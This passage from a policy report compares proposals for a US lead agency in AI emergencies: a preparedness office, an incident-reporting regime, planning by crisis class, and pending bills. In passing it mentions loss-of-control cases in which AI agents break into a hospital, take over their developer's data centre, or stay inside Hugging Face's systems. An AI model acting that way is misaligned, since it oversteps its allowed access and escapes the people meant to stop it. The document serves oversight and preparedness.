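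A White House lead would also have few staff and would depend on agencies for almost all practical work. To avoid the double instructions that some FEMA task forces received during the pandemic, the lead would have to make the policy decisions and let one agency direct the daily work.

### An AI emergency preparedness office

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a dedicated office for AI emergencies. They worried that officials might not act on a first warning. A junior official might receive a credible report about a dangerous model and not know whom to tell. A senior official might dismiss the same report because the ability to speed up AI research sounds less alarming than the ability to make a weapon.

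The office would have several jobs:

- forecast which AI capabilities could threaten security;
- stay in regular contact with developers;
- write emergency plans and coordinate with other agencies;
- advise agencies and Congress on how to prepare;
- alert the President and the national security advisers when an emergency begins.

Wasil and colleagues modelled their proposed AI office on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the government set up after COVID-19 to prepare for later pandemics. The AI office would employ specialists in emergency management, defence and risk as well as AI researchers. They also recommended a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as at nuclear plants.

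If all this existed, the engineer would reach someone who understood her call. The office would alert the President's advisers and follow a plan with a flowchart, contacts at the developer and its cloud provider, and the conditions for starting an emergency response. For a loss of control, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt further development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts, all within 48 hours.

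They assign those steps to "the federal government" in general. The office's listed duties do not include ordering a developer to stop, so someone else would have to do it. A separate recommendation calls for clearer responsibilities among the agencies, through emergency plans, briefings, exercises and written agreements between departments. The office could take on that work. It would then prepare a lead assignment and keep it up to date, and another agency would probably carry it out.

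Under this division, a small office could specialise in preparing for unusual incidents without maintaining the large staff needed to respond to them. But it would have little influence during an incident if the President didn't accept its plans or the agencies didn't practise them. The plans would also need updating as rules changed. For example, President Biden's reporting requirements for developers were in force when Wasil and colleagues wrote, but no longer are.

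### Compulsory reporting to an agency that coordinates containment

An incident-reporting law could give one agency a role in containing incidents as well as information about them. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) sets out such a law in three phases, borrowing from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

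In the first phase, before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help someone without hacking expertise attack vital infrastructure. If the developer then discovers that the model is helping a user carry out an attack on an electricity substation, it must report this, even if the attack fails.

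The definition gives a company's staff something concrete to check an event against, instead of having to predict whether it could cause a disaster. It also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government could review each case before release to make sure it covers the main dangers.

In the second phase, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer and the agency would each keep designated contacts, and the agency could run a round-the-clock emergency phone line. The developer would describe the incident, its effects and the steps it had taken so far. If the danger continued, the agency would coordinate containment among companies and other parts of government. After an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, for instance, it might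 bring together the electricity companies and the agencies that could help restore power.

Ortega's 24-hour limit is similar to those in other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on how serious the event is, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of certain organisms. His examples of containment are less reassuring. By his account, the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within an hour of the first crash on 11 September 2001, but it already controlled that airspace. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, about 56 hours passed before Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation. An AI agency whose only job was to coordinate might also depend on someone else to act.

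The agency would get its strongest powers in the third phase, after the immediate danger had passed. It could investigate the cause, examine the developer's documents and get extensive access to the model. It could then require every relevant developer to improve its security. These powers would reduce the risk of a second incident.

The proposal covers only models that developers have released to the public, so it would miss the data centre case and would have missed the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal models too. Even then, the 24 hours would start only when the developer discovered the incident, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until a week after the attack had ended.

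### A different lead for each class of crisis

An agency that suits one AI emergency may be wrong for another, so the government could name several leads. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends assigning a lead institution to each class of crisis in advance and, where possible, a particular office within it, which it describes as relatively cheap. It also recommends that governments check whether they already have working relationships with the developers, suppliers and foreign regulators they would need.

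A team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, published the paper in August 2026. The first author is also at the University of Oxford. The recommendation is based partly on a pilot of a planning method that defence and homeland security officials already use. Planners imagine many different disasters, rather than predicting the most likely one, and ask what the government would have to be able to do in each.

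#### How the method works

The researchers chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether many people or only a few had access to the system. Each feature had two possible values, which gives eight combinations per class. They looked for scenarios to fill these combinations and compiled a library of 28.

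They then listed 65 things a government might need to do. Each entry combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "models" or "computing infrastructure". For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need in this scenario?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Is it necessary, because nothing else could realistically replace it?

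The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Another rule counts only capabilities that score 3 for effectiveness, meaning they could change the course of the crisis.

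#### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. They describe the numbers as illustrative. With that caution, several results bear on who should lead:

- All but one of the 13 capabilities usually needed preparation before the crisis.
- Bringing government institutions together, and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule.
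- When only decisive actions counted, bringing institutions together qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent, the highest share.
- Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them.

The difference between coordinating a response and containing a system supports the worry about false assurance. The researchers judge that a coordinator would help in many kinds of emergency but would rarely be enough to end one. The power to contain a system would matter in fewer cases but could decide the outcome of those.

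The pilot also bears on the common objection that general emergency plans are enough. The researchers judged that governments could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis with existing institutions, but would have much less to rely on in a loss of control or a concentration of power. This agrees with the hypothetical cases under current American rules, where theft of a model's weights had clear leads and source containment had none. The agreement is only modest support, because the researchers assumed a generally competent government in their ratings and did not measure what American agencies can do. But it suggests that general plans would be enough for some AI emergencies and not for others.

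#### Whether a fixed lead would suit the wrong crisis

A lead named in advance could be wrong for the crisis that happens if it differs from the one planners imagined. Mengesha and colleagues give examples of this danger. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but British planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national scenarios that officials once used to plan for emergencies involved terrorism, which skewed their list of needed capabilities.

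Several leads would reduce this risk, but the pilot raises a problem for the team's own recommendation, because scenarios within the same class differed in what they required about as much as scenarios from different classes. Loss of control, for instance, includes both agents that break into a hospital and agents that take over their developer's data centre. The first requires people who can restore patient care, and the second requires someone who can get the machines turned off. A label such as "loss of control" may therefore be too broad to identify the right agency.

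The government could treat the assigned lead as a default. That agency would start work when the incident was first reported, and the President could replace it once officials understood the incident better. The plan would need to explain how to hand over the work and notify everyone affected. FEMA's staff had no such plan when they took over from HHS in March 2020. A default lead would still be better than waiting to choose one, as long as officials were willing to change it.

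On the first day of the data centre incident, the lead agency for loss of control would receive the engineer's report from CISA and bring in any other agencies it needed. Mengesha and colleagues leave the choice of agency to each government. Choosing a lead for concentration of power would be especially awkward, because an agency inside the executive branch might have to respond to senior officials who were using AI to concentrate power.

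### What the bills would require

Congress has focused on incident reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to the office of Representative Lieu, a California Democrat, the bill would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones.

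The bill would give Commerce useful information and a reason to hire staff who could understand it. The published descriptions do not put the department in charge of a response. The seven-day reporting deadline is also too long for leading one. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for three days, so a developer that used the full week could report a similar attack after it was over.

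Lieu's office described the bill in an article whose title refers to a kill switch. A law requiring developers to build one would help with the technical side of source containment, because a developer that had planned for a shutdown could carry it out faster. Someone would still have to decide when to use it, and if the law left that decision to the developer, the executives in the data centre case could keep their machines running.

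In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar companies from retaliating against people who report serious dangers from AI. CNAS found that Congress had taken no further action on it by November 2025.

States have gone further. California's frontier model law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. New York's RAISE Act, which also includes a reporting duty, applies from January 2027.

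| Measure | Status | What it mainly requires | Does it name a federal response lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 2026 | Reports to the Commerce Department | Not in the published descriptions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Protection for people who report dangers | Not in the published descriptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports to the state | No; a state law cannot assign one |
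| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Incident reports | No; a state law cannot assign one |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws rest on the assumption that the recipient can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. That assumption is doubtful in the United States. California's emergency office could hear about an incident before any federal agency and, like the engineer, would then have to work out whom to call in Washington.

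Both federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law first. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could add a response lead then.

### Comparing the designs

The entries below are judgements, because nobody has tried any of these designs in an AI emergency. "Illustration" marks a design that is not a published proposal.

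| Design | Power to stop a model | Technical skill | Staff | Trust of developers | Conflict between investigating and helping | Survival under a new president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment lead under PPD-41 (illustration) | Nothing new without Congress | Good, if CAISI takes part | Few specialists | Fairly good | Low, because the FBI investigates | Weak; a president can revoke it |
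| CISA leads everything (illustration) | Only over civilian agencies' systems | Strong on networks, weaker on models | Experienced but depleted | Fairly good | Low | Agency secure, role less so |
| NSA leads everything (illustration) | Only over national security systems | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Moderate, because it also collects intelligence | Agency secure, role less so |
| CAISI as lead for AI risks (CNAS) | None | Strong on models | Very few | Good | Low | Weak |
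| White House working group (CNAS) | Can ask the President to act | Borrowed from agencies | Very few | Depends on the officials | Low | Weak |
| Preparedness office (Wasil and colleagues) | None specified | Potentially strong | New recruits | Potentially good | Low, unless it also inspects | Better if Congress creates it |
| Reporting regime (Ortega) | Coordination first, binding rules later | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Mixed | High, because one agency does both | Fairly strong, as a statute |
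| One lead for each class (Mengesha and colleagues) | Depends on each agency | Potentially the best match | Mostly existing staff | Varies | Varies | Depends on whether it is in law |

Trust matters most where the government cannot compel cooperation. Developers have shared information with CAISI voluntarily, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said its testers helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards. But CNAS reported that lawyers had advised one leading developer not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. A developer would have even more to lose by sharing information openly during an incident.

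This is a reason to keep investigators and helpers separate, as PPD-41 does. The Justice Department's new AI task force makes that separation more important. According to National Law Review, the task force will coordinate cases and develop guidance for evaluating companies' compliance measures. A company might reasonably worry that anything it told the FBI on the first day could reach the department's civil lawyers. If the Justice Department led the whole response, the company would have no one outside the department to tell.

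Another way to separate the roles comes from aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. CNAS proposes a similar full-time review board for AI, with the power to demand evidence. The board would also protect companies from some liability to encourage them to cooperate. It could investigate the causes of an incident while the response lead concentrates on containment.

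A separate board would need a firmer legal basis than its closest predecessor, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which a presidential order created. That board had completed three major investigations and was looking into Chinese intrusions at telecommunications companies when the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CAISI has lasted longer, but it has had three names since the government founded it in November 2023, and its duties have changed with its name.

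A statute would protect a lead agency better than a directive would, though it could not guarantee that the agency had enough staff or the President's attention. It might also make the wrong choice of agency hard to change. Congress could avoid this by requiring the President to name a lead for AI incidents, publish the name and announce any change immediately. The White House could still change the assignment to suit new kinds of AI systems, and developers and governors would always know whom to call.
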